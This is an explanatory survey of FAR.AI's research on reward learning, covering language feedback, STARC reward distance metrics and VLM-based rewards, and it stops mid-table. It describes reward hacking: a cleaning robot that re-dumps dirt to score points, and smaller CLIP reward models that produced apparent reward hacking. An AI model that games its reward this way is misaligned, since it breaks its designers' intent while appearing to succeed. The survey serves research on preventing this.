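# FAR.AI's posts and papers on reward learning and specifying goals for AI systems

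## What has FAR.AI published about giving AI systems their goals?

FAR.AI is a non-profit AI safety research institute in Berkeley, California. Part of its published work concerns how people can tell an AI system what they want it to do. Most of that work deals with reward functions, which are rules that score each step of a system's behaviour, with higher scores for more desired behaviour. The best-known pieces are STARC, a family of measures of how different two reward functions are, and VLM-RM, which takes rewards from a model trained on images and text. Several smaller projects cover written feedback, what language models represent about human wellbeing, and shared software.

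Suppose the maker of a cleaning robot awards it one point for every gram of dirt that enters its bin. This rule is the reward function. At first the robot moves more or less at random, and a training program adjusts it so that movements that earned points become more frequent. This trial-and-error procedure is called reinforcement learning (RL), and the rule by which the trained robot chooses its next movement is its policy. The maker wanted a clean floor, but a robot that tips its bin onto the carpet and vacuums up the same dirt again will outscore one that cleans the room once and stops. The reward function is misspecified, meaning that it differs from what its designer intended. Getting a high score on the given reward without producing the intended result is called reward hacking.

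The maker could patch the rule by subtracting points for dirt released, then for broken vases, then for noise at night. Reward learning instead infers the reward function from data about what people want. The data may be demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot around the room, written comments, or comparisons, in which the owner watches two recordings and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on many human judgements, then use RL to train the system with the model's output as the reward. The reward model can also be wrong. If the preferred recordings all happen to show sunlit rooms, it may give points for sunlight.

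### The value alignment category of 2023

FAR.AI began work in July 2022, aiming to take up research agendas too large for individual academics and too early for most companies, and then to expand the ones that worked. Its year-end round-up, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), listed 12 full-time staff, 13 academic papers, a coworking space and a series of workshops for machine-learning researchers. The organisation has grown since then, with more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025, according to its *News* page.

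In *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (November 2023), FAR.AI sorted its research into three categories: science of robustness, model evaluation and value alignment. In its robustness work, it studied whether AI systems, including superhuman ones, will stay vulnerable to inputs that an adversary designs to make them fail. The main result by then was an attack that beat superhuman Go programs. Model evaluation covered tests of a system's outward behaviour and inspection of its inner workings. In its value alignment work, FAR.AI studied how to learn reliable reward functions from human data.

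FAR.AI's case for value alignment starts from the idea that a reward function is a natural way to represent what people value, and that RL can turn one into a policy. In realistic settings nobody can write the function by hand, so developers have to learn it from people, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did with variants of RLHF for GPT-4 and Claude 2. Even subtle errors in the learned function can have dangerous consequences. FAR.AI therefore aimed for "higher bandwidth, more sample-efficient methods" for users to communicate their preferences, meaning methods that let people convey more with each judgement and that need fewer judgements for training.

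Both measure how much effort communication takes, not whether the learned reward is correct, although richer information should leave less room for error. The smaller projects below mostly tested whether a model can learn from what people tell it, and they also seldom checked whether the resulting goal was right.

### Pleasantness in language-model embeddings

Scott Emmons, a co-founder of FAR.AI, led a project on whether a language model already holds information about what people find pleasant before anyone trains it on such judgements. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) used the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement. That part contains about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios, which crowdworkers ranked by pleasantness from the viewpoint of a typical person in the United States. For example, a new toothbrush with soft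 bristles ranks above one that hurts the gums.

The method starts from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent pieces of text. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, each list has 1,536 entries. The researchers applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and kept only the first direction. This gives each scenario S a single coordinate, P(S). A logistic regression then uses the difference P(S) − P(T) to predict whether S is more pleasant than another scenario T. With only one dimension, the regression needs the human labels for little more than determining which direction is more pleasant.

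This single number ordered 73.7% of the test pairs correctly, where guessing would get about half. BERT-large, an older language model, had reached 74.6% after training on the whole labelled dataset. The 73.7% came from a "paired" variant, which analyses differences between embeddings, and the best result for scenarios taken one at a time was 68.4%. But in the later paper, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) reported 73.9% from scenarios taken one at a time, with no added prompt, and had only low confidence that pairs gave any advantage. Their best figure was 81.84%, using 300 directions instead of one. They also cited another team's 88% from GPT-4 with careful prompting alone.

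The experiment has limits as evidence about specifying goals. Freire and colleagues point out that the choice of dataset is a form of supervision. Crowdworkers wrote the scenarios to differ in pleasantness, so it is less surprising that pleasantness is the main direction of variation. The labels also leave out long-term effects and the views of people outside a few English-speaking countries. FAR.AI's November update described the direction as one for common-sense moral judgements, but the experiment tested only pleasantness, and the researchers listed commonsense morality as future work. Comments under the LessWrong copy of *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* made the harsher criticism that the ETHICS questions have little to do with human values, and that a direction for them matters to alignment about as much as a direction for resemblance to a chair.

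The objection is fair for human values in general, but the results still support the narrower conclusion that pre-trained models contain information about ordinary human preferences that a reward model could use. Nobody in this project trained a policy on the number, so the results don't show how well it would work as a reward.

### Learning from written feedback

FAR.AI presented written feedback as the next logical step, since people can state their preferences in sentences if a model has some grasp of human preferences. The first feedback paper came out more than a year before the wellbeing post, however. A comparison of two recordings carries at most one bit of information and doesn't explain why the person preferred one of them, whereas a sentence can. The forum post *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* gives the example of a system that cannot tell whether the human preferred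 its behaviour because it reached the goal or because it ran to the right.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tried the idea on summaries of Reddit posts. For each of 100 posts, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions wrote a summary, the researchers wrote a comment on what was wrong with it, and the model used the comment to write 20 revised summaries. A program picked the revision whose embedding was closest to the comment's, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on the chosen revisions. On 100 new posts, human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. The figure was 44% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries.

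The 2022 claim that 100 samples of feedback are enough to teach summarisation did not hold up well at larger scale. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues hired annotators to comment on 5,000 summaries and to write better reference summaries, which evaluators preferred to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time. With 100 samples, the method now did worse than the instruction-following model without fine-tuning. Choosing revisions by similarity to the comment also worked no better than choosing at random. The team suspected that its own comments in 2022 had been unusually helpful, since they often described what the improved text should contain, whereas the annotators' comments varied more.

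For the larger study, the team replaced the similarity score with a language model's judgement of whether the new text incorporates the feedback. The score R(x) of a revision x is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". In the mathematical account, training should bring the model close to a target distribution proportional to exp(βR(x)), where a larger β concentrates the target on the highest-scoring texts. As β goes to infinity, only the best revision x* counts, and the objective reduces to maximising log π(x*), the log-probability that the model π assigns to that revision, which is ordinary supervised learning. FAR.AI described the work in an update as a way to learn a reward function from language feedback. That description is loose, because the scorer is an existing language model with a prompt, and no step fits a reward function to the human comments.

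The results with all 5,000 samples, measured by how often evaluators preferred a summary to the new human-written one, were as follows.

| Training method | Preferred to human summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following model, no fine-tuning | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's initial summaries | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuning on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuning on revisions made with written feedback | 31.3% |
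| The same, plus a reward model choosing the best of 64 | 50.8% |

The last row comes from a separate evaluation with different comparison summaries. Its reward model learned from simple comparisons, the kind of data that written feedback was supposed to improve on. Using that reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-following model, without any written feedback, beat every fine-tuning method at every sample size, though it took more computation per answer. The two kinds of feedback seem to carry different information, since combining them worked best, but the study doesn't support the idea that written feedback can replace comparisons.

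A companion study, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), dealt with computer code. The researchers paid people to explain the mistakes that a model with 6.1 billion parameters had made on beginner-level Python tasks. They trained a second copy of the model to repair programs using such explanations. They then kept the repairs that passed the tasks' unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's output) and fine-tuned the original model on 78 of them. With 122 pieces of feedback in all, the share of test tasks that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 26% to 36%. The share was 33% after training on human-written repairs, and at most 25% after training on feedback and repairs from another language model.

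Unit tests defined success in this study, so the explanations helped the model reach a goal that a program could already check. The study is good evidence that models can learn efficiently from explanations, but weak evidence about tasks where nobody can write the test. Explanations are also expensive. Writing one together with a repair took annotators 27 minutes on average and cost $23 per sample.

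The team acknowledged in its forum post that its papers had not demonstrated higher sample efficiency, and that comparisons are much easier to collect than good written comments. RLHF also stores human effort in a reward model that developers can reuse, while the feedback method needs new comments for each output it improves. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, a peer-reviewed journal article, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) combined the summarisation and code studies, and claimed better sample efficiency only relative to training on demonstrations.

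### The imitation library

Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) released *imitation*, which contains tested versions of seven existing algorithms that researchers can compare new reward-learning methods with. A new method looks better than it is when the old one is badly programmed, and the release was meant to reduce that risk. Three of the algorithms infer a reward function from demonstrations, three mainly copy the demonstrated behaviour, and one learns a reward function from comparisons between fragments of behaviour, as RLHF does. Automated tests cover 98% of the code.

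The team benchmarked four of the algorithms on five simulated bodies that learn to walk, hop or swim. Most scored close to the expert they learned from. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward, failed on a four-legged body called Ant, scoring −110 compared with 2,408 for the expert and −356 for random movement. The published benchmarks don't include the algorithm that learns from comparisons, which is the closest of the seven to current practice with language models.

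The library provides infrastructure for work on specifying goals. Its benchmarks score behaviour against the simulator's own reward function, so they measure whether an algorithm produces competent movement, but not how close an inferred reward function is to the true one.

### Authorship and places of publication

FAR.AI's website lists all of this work, but its share in it varies a good deal.

| Work | First author | FAR.AI's part | Form |
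|---|---|---|---|
| Written feedback, 100 samples | Jérémy Scheurer, New York University | No author gives it as an affiliation | Paper, April 2022 |
| Written feedback, 5,000 samples and code | Scheurer; Angelica Chen, New York University | Four authors of each paper list it | Two papers, March 2023; journal version, 2024 |
| *imitation* | Adam Gleave, UC Berkeley and FAR.AI | Six of ten authors | Software and paper, 2022 |
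| Wellbeing in embeddings | Pedro Freire, then at FAR.AI | Four of five authors | Blog post, 2023; paper, 2024 |
| VLM-RM | Juan Rocamonde, FAR.AI research fellow | First author | Paper and full blog post, October 2023 |
| STARC | Joar Skalse, University of Oxford | Gleave, fifth of six authors | Paper, 2023; conference version, 2024 |

The 100-sample paper thus predates FAR.AI, which later cited it as a highlight, although Scheurer went on to work there, according to his profile on FAR.AI's website, *Jérémy Scheurer*. VLM-RM is closer to an in-house project. Rocamonde's profile, *Juan Rocamonde*, lists the paper and a blog post explaining it to a wider audience.

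FAR.AI's site has no plain-language post about STARC. Gleave, the chief executive, co-authored the paper, and the site has a research page that gives its abstract and cites it as Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *STARC*. The paper had been public since September 2023, but FAR.AI did not include it in its November 2023 highlights. The first author, Skalse (2025), in *STARC*, explained the definitions and theorems in plain language on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, in the fourth part of a series on the theory of reward learning.

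## How can one measure whether a learned reward is close to the intended one?

Researchers often test a reward-learning method on a task whose intended reward function they already know, such as a simulated robot task. To compare the learned reward function with the intended one, they need a measure of the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues developed the STARC metrics because the obvious comparisons are misleading.

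### Why the obvious checks fail

Subtracting one reward function from the other can be a misleading way to measure how close they are. Suppose a system repeatedly chooses among three actions whose intended rewards are (3, 0, 0), and the learned reward function assigns them (22, 7, 7). The straight-line (L2) distance between these lists is about 21.4, yet both favour exactly the same behaviour, because the second is the first multiplied by 5, plus 7. The rewards (0.01, 0, 0) and (−0.01, 0, 0) are only 0.02 apart, although the best action under one is the worst under the other.

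Researchers can also check the learned reward on a test set of examples kept out of training. A good result shows that the learned reward is accurate on examples of that kind. But reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, which may be behaviour that the test set doesn't contain. Skalse later worked on this problem with Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and others in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*, which the ML Anthology lists as a 2025 conference paper.

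The most direct check is to train a policy on the learned reward and score its behaviour with the intended one. This takes a lot of computation, and a poor score may come from failed training rather than a wrong reward. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) add in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that learning a policy by trial and error can be unsafe in areas such as healthcare and self-driving vehicles.

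### Differences that do not affect behaviour

A better measure would count only the differences that can change behaviour. In the standard mathematical model, a system in state s takes an action a and moves to a next state s′. A transition function τ gives the probability of each next state, and the reward function gives the step the number R(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. J(π) is the total discounted reward that a policy π earns on average, and V^π(s) is the same average when starting from state s. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies the same way by J.

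Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank by total reward. Neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. For example, shaping might give a cleaning robot points for approaching a dirty room and take them away when it leaves. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for the one belonging to the starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount.

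S′-redistribution also preserves the order. It changes how the reward depends on the next state but keeps the average for each state and action. Suppose that driving forward takes the robot onto carpet or tile with equal probability. Giving 2 points for carpet and none for tile is then equivalent to giving 1 point for either, because the robot can't choose which surface it reaches. Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2023 that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other.

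### EPIC and DARD

Adam Gleave and four co-authors introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) in 2020, before FAR.AI existed. EPIC first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and an action A, drawn independently from distributions that the researcher chooses. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted functions over random transitions. The distance runs from 0, for functions that agree perfectly, to 1, for exact opposites. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

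EPIC ignores the environment's transition function τ when it draws next states. Researchers can therefore compute it without knowing τ, but it can't remove S′-redistribution. In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which does use τ in its averages. DARD is still designed to remove only potential shaping, and Skalse and colleagues showed that rewards for impossible transitions can affect it.

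### Building a STARC metric

A STARC metric removes both kinds of change in its first step. A canonicalisation function c maps all reward functions that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution to one representative. The second step divides the result by its size, using any norm n (a standard measure of a vector's length), so that scale no longer matters. The third measures the distance m between the two standardised functions:

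d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), where s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R)).

A function that is zero everywhere after the first step stays as it is. For c, Skalse and colleagues recommend Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL) as the easiest to estimate in large environments:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)], with S′ drawn from τ(s, a).

The policy π can be any fixed policy, such as choosing at random. Averaging over S′ removes S′-redistribution. The two value terms remove potential shaping, because shaping with Φ lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s), which cancels what the shaping added to the reward. The result measures how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

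The three-action example has only one state, so with a uniformly random π, V^π is the mean reward divided by 1 − γ, and the formula subtracts the mean reward from each action's reward. The results below use L2 norms.

| Reward function | After subtracting the mean | After rescaling to length 1 | Distance from intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0), intended | (2, −1, −1) | (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) | 0 |
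| (22, 7, 7) | (10, −5, −5) | (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) | 0 |
| (3, 1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0, −1.5) | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | 0.52 |

The reward (3, 1.5, 0) ranks the best action highest, so a perfectly trained policy would lose nothing. However, it misjudges other policies. Always taking the second action earns 1.5 per step under this reward, as does tossing a fair coin between the first and the third. Under the intended reward, the two policies earn 0 and 1.5, and the possible range is 0 to 3. Switching from the coin toss to the second action therefore looks harmless under the learned reward but loses half the possible range, and no other switch that looks harmless loses more.

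S′-redistribution has no effect in an example this small because there is only one possible next state. EPIC with uniform distributions therefore gives 0.26, which differs from the STARC value only by a factor of two.

### Upper and lower bounds on regret

Regret is the amount of intended reward lost by following one policy instead of another. Let R₁ be the intended reward function and R₂ the learned one, with J₁ and J₂ the corresponding totals. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

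J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

If the distance is small, switching to any policy that scores at least as high as the current one under the learned reward can lose only a small share of the intended reward's range. This holds when training stops early or only partly succeeds, as well as when optimisation is perfect.

A distance is *complete* if the reverse also holds. There must be a positive constant L such that, for any R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies satisfies J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and

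J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

A large distance then always reflects a real possibility of loss. (The full definition also requires distance 0 between two functions that each give all policies the same value.) Every STARC metric is both sound and complete. A distance with both properties is unique up to bilipschitz equivalence, meaning that any two such distances d₁ and d₂ satisfy ℓ · d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ u · d₁ for some positive constants ℓ and u.

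EPIC has a regret bound too, but a different one:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · L₂(R₁) · D_EPIC(R₁, R₂).

The bound compares the loss with L₂(R₁), the overall size of the numbers in the reward function, rather than with the range of totals that policies can achieve, and L₂(R₁) can be huge even when that range is tiny. The proof that EPIC is not sound relies on this gap. It takes two opposite reward functions and adds to both the same large part, which no policy can influence.

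A small case built the same way has two buttons and a fair coin that is flipped after each press, whichever button the system chose. The intended reward gives 1 point for the left button, and the learned reward gives 1 point for the right. Both also add 100 points for heads and subtract 100 for tails. The coin's points average to zero for every policy, so the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, and optimizing the learned reward can lose the entire range of intended reward between the best and worst policies. But the coin's points dominate the correlation between the rewards, so the EPIC distance, again with uniform distributions, is only about 0.005. EPIC's bound still holds because the coin makes L₂(R₁) about 283. VAL averages out the coin's points, which leaves a STARC distance of 2, the maximum with L2 norms.

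EPIC isn't complete either, since it can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment. But its bound holds with the same constant in every environment, whereas a STARC distance applies to one transition function. Skalse and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful limitation of STARC, because VAL needs only samples from the environment, and researchers can take them from wherever they want to evaluate the reward. Their argument holds only if researchers can sample from the environment where the system will operate.

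### The experiments

The team also tested how well the distances track regret in practice. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The test measured regret only for the best policy for each reward function, which is narrower than the worst case in the theorems. These are some of the correlations with regret:

| First step | Norms for rescaling and distance | Correlation with regret |
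|---|---|---|
| EPIC | L2, as in the original | 0.778 |
| DARD | L2, as in the original | 0.782 |
| VAL (STARC) | L2 | 0.856 |
| VAL (STARC) | L1 | 0.873 |

VAL beat EPIC's first step in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms that the team tried with both. The choice of norms affected both methods, but it affected EPIC's first step far more, and its correlation fell to 0.052 with one pair. The improvement over the original EPIC is consistent but moderate. The tests used random environments, which may not resemble real tasks.

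A second test used Reacher, a simulated arm that moves towards a target. Its states and actions are continuous, so the team had to estimate distances from samples. The estimated distance from the intended reward was 0.90 for a version that differed only by potential shaping, 1.26 for one with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the intended reward.

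The estimates are in the right order, but the true distance of the shaped version is 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error mainly to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute values. The estimate for the opposite reward was too low, since its exact distance is 2. With sampling, the estimates therefore ranged from roughly 0.9 to 1.7 instead of from 0 to 2. Such estimates can help rank candidate rewards but can't show that a learned reward is close enough to be safe.

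### How complete is the answer?

Skalse and colleagues concluded that they had provided "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure distance between reward functions. The theorems support this for one precise meaning of the question, but they relate distance to worst-case regret only up to constant factors, so the ratio between the two can vary. In the three-action example, a distance of 0.52 corresponds to a worst-case regret of half the range. Reversing the intended reward nearly quadruples the distance, to 2, but only doubles the regret, to the whole range. The constants U and L also depend on the environment, and the theorems don't guarantee that they are close together. A researcher who measures a distance of 0.3 therefore can't tell from that number alone how much reward is at risk.

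The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions. Researchers can still compute the metrics in continuous environments, as in Reacher, but without the proven guarantees.

The largest obstacle to using distance metrics in practice is that someone must already know the intended reward function. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore considers them most suitable when the data include true rewards.

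*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the advantage in those cases is that nobody has to train a policy. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) object that a true reward is often impractical to obtain. They direct this at EPIC and DARD, but it applies equally to STARC. They instead compare a person's ranking of behaviours with the ranking that a reward function implies, and score the match from −1 to 1. In a study with 11 practitioners, those with access to this score chose reward functions that produced good policies 41% more often. But the score covers only behaviours that the person has ranked, so it has the same weakness as a test set.

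Nyanhongo and colleagues criticise STARC because VAL requires value functions, which take repeated updates to compute. They find this somewhat contradictory in a method meant to avoid computationally intensive training. The objection has some force, although estimating the value of one fixed policy doesn't require searching for a good one. They also fault EPIC for needing rewards for most possible transitions. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but a system that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their own measure, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adapts EPIC's approach to data with many transitions missing.

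Several recent applied papers still use EPIC. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) and *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) use it for rewards learned from images. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, uses it in a study of language models that write and revise reward code. The researchers found almost no relation between a reward's EPIC distance from the benchmark's own reward and the trained policy's score. The correlations were −0.08 on one set of simulated robot tasks and +0.08 on another, though they reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks.

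This finding is consistent with the regret bounds, which concern the worst pair of policies rather than the policy that training produces. The reward (3, 1.5, 0) is also some distance from the intended one and still leads to the best action. But the finding suggests that distance may poorly predict the result of a particular training run.

### Skalse's research programme

A mathematical proof can cover every possible intended reward function, so nobody has to know the right one. Skalse mainly used STARC for such proofs. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, examines methods that infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. These methods must make an assumption about how people turn preferences into actions, for example that they choose the best action with some random error. Any such assumption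 will be partly wrong, so Skalse studied how wrong it can be while the inferred reward stays close to the person's true one.

Skalse and Abate used a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 1. They proved for a wide range of standard models that even a tiny error in either the assumed discount factor or the assumed transition function rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5. Skalse concluded that there is currently little hope of learning human preferences through inverse reinforcement learning, but noted that some of the results rest on unrealistic models of behaviour.

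The thesis belongs to a wider programme, set out in Skalse's *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, to establish which methods reliably learn a good reward function, how much data they need, and how to optimise a reward safely when its error has a known limit. Skalse argues that rewards are worth working on because imitation keeps a system close to what people can already do, while optimising a reward can take it further. Skalse thought a mathematical theory of how to specify goals correctly might be possible within one to three years.

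Much of that theory was still missing in 2025. Most of the results covered a single system that could observe its whole environment. Skalse also considered the choice of distance metric an open question. A stricter metric would require two reward functions to rank policies the same way in every environment, but nobody had found the exact conditions under which they do. A looser one might require only that they have the same best policies. Skalse had also done much less work on how wrong assumptions affect RLHF than on how they affect inverse reinforcement learning.

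## Can a one-sentence description replace a hand-written reward function?

Distance metrics such as STARC need an intended reward function, but for many tasks nobody has managed to write one. A reward function for kneeling, for example, would have to define the pose by joint angles, heights and points of contact. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) instead described each task in one sentence and took the reward from a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images and text together. With this method, called VLM-RM, a simulated humanoid robot learned to kneel, do the splits and hold three other poses. Later studies of robots handling objects have found short descriptions much less dependable.

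### From a sentence to a reward

The VLM in these experiments was CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which has one encoder for text and another for images. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and training on captioned images brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. To compute a reward, the simulator renders the robot's current state s as an image, and the program takes the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

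R(s) = T · I(s) / (‖T‖ ‖I(s)‖).

Here T is the vector for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and I(s) is the vector for the image. The reward is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A standard RL algorithm trains the policy on this reward. Nobody labels any behaviour or trains CLIP further, which is why the title describes the method as "zero-shot". Because CLIP scores one image at a time, the sentence can specify a state to reach, but not a movement or a sequence of steps.

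### Goal-baseline regularisation

The image vector also contains information that has nothing to do with the task, such as the look of the background. Rocamonde and colleagues proposed an optional correction that uses a second sentence describing the scene in its default state, such as "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and x be the vectors for the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the image, each rescaled to length 1. The corrected reward is

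R_reg(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj_L(x) + (1 − α) · x − g‖²,

where L is the line through b and g, and proj_L(x) is the point on that line closest to x. The setting α runs from 0, which gives plain cosine similarity, to 1, which keeps only the image's position along the line.

Suppose the goal is g = (1, 0, 0), the baseline is b = (0, 1, 0), and two images have the vectors (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both images have a similarity of 0.6 to the goal. The first also has a component in a third direction that neither sentence describes, while the second has one in the direction of the baseline. Full projection moves the first image to (0.8, 0.2, 0), near the goal, and the second to (0.4, 0.6, 0), nearer the baseline.

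| Image | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The correction helps if the third direction represents the colour of the floor, but full projection hides a failure if that direction represents the robot lying on its side. Rocamonde and colleagues could not be sure that the line captures everything relevant, so they made α tunable and found that most intermediate values worked better than either extreme.

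### CartPole and MountainCar

The researchers first tried the method on two classic control problems with known rewards. In CartPole a cart has to balance a pole, and in MountainCar a car has to reach the top of a hill. The researchers removed the rules that end an attempt early, because these leak information about the task. If an attempt ends when the pole falls, any positive reward teaches the system to keep the pole up.

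In CartPole, the CLIP reward was highest with the pole upright for every value of α. In MountainCar, which has very plain graphics, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but rose so unevenly towards it that no agent learned the task. The researchers then gave the mountain and the car more realistic textures. With the new textures and the regularisation, the reward had much the same shape as the hill. Agents reached 100% success on CartPole and on the textured MountainCar for most values of α.

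This is probably because CLIP's training data included few images like the original drawing. The designer therefore shifts some of the work from writing a reward function to making the scene look realistic.

### Poses of a humanoid robot

The main experiment used a humanoid in the MuJoCo physics simulator. For each of eight poses, the researchers used the first sentence they wrote, with no regularisation. They trained with four random seeds and chose the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. A single rater, also an author of the paper, then watched 100 attempts of 100 steps each. An attempt succeeded if the robot held the pose for at least half of the steps.

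| Pose | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Side splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the robot's round feet make standing on one leg very hard or impossible. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, and CLIP may not detect such small differences. More work on the prompts and training settings did not greatly improve these three poses. Regularisation didn't either, and it made them worse at higher values of α.

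Each figure in the table comes from the best of several runs, so it shows what the method can achieve, not how often a single run works. The rater's criteria were also more detailed than the one-sentence descriptions. For example, kneeling required both knees on the floor and no loss of balance. "A humanoid robot kneeling" was enough because pictures of kneeling usually show those things. Pictures might not show a task's more unusual requirements, so a one-sentence description that leaves them out might not be enough.

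The simulator's appearance mattered here too. With the original colours and camera, kneeling succeeded in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%.

### The effect of model size

The team also trained the kneeling task with four sizes of CLIP, using two seeds. Success was 0% with the three smaller models and 100% with the largest. To see whether the rewards improved as abruptly, an author labelled a set of images as kneeling or not kneeling, and the team computed the EPIC distance between each model's rewards and these labels. For a goal that is either reached or not, this distance depends only on how strongly the reward correlates with the labels. The distance fell smoothly as the models grew, even though success rose abruptly.

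The two results are compatible because training favours the highest-scoring pose, however good the correlation is over all the images. Suppose a model gives kneeling images 0.30 on average and other images 0.20, but gives one rare crouch 0.35. The correlation may look good, but training will tend to produce the crouch. A designer should therefore also check which behaviours score highest before training on a reward model. Here, the labelled images came from a training run with the largest model, so the team could not have computed the distance before any training.

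### The claims and their limits

Rocamonde and colleagues described VLM-RMs as "remarkably robust as long as the VLM is large enough", and expected larger models to overcome most of CLIP's limitations. Their evidence for robustness was that they had seen little reward hacking on a handful of poses. In *VLM-RM*, FAR.AI's post about the work, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) reported that smaller CLIP models had produced behaviour that looked like reward hacking in preliminary experiments, and that this went away with bigger models. They still called robustness to optimisation the first major open question.

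Lindner and colleagues also acknowledged a limit that better models will not remove. If the description leaves out part of what the person wants, the reward will be misspecified, and this risk grows with the complexity of the task. They therefore considered independent monitoring crucial in practice, and suggested that for complex tasks a VLM could discuss the specification with the user. They presented the basic method as a toy model of schemes in which pre-trained models oversee other AI systems, not as a way to align powerful AI.

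### Did larger models give better rewards?

Early evidence from Google DeepMind supported the forecast. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) used CLIP's similarity scores to give an agent a yes-or-no reward. The agent received it when the image matched the goal sentence clearly better than a set of alternative goals. Across models from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, larger ones gave more accurate rewards and produced better agents in a simulated house. The team saw no reward hacking within its training budget. But the wording of the goal made a large difference. For opening apps on a phone, a description of the finished state ("Screenshot of [app] on Android") worked better than an instruction ("Open [app]").

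Newer work mostly uses VLMs that take in a whole video and answer questions about it. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 of them on 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot. Each model had to rate how far the robot had got with its task, from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). These are some of the average errors, in levels on that scale:

| Rank | Model | Average error |
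|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 |
| 16 | Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 |

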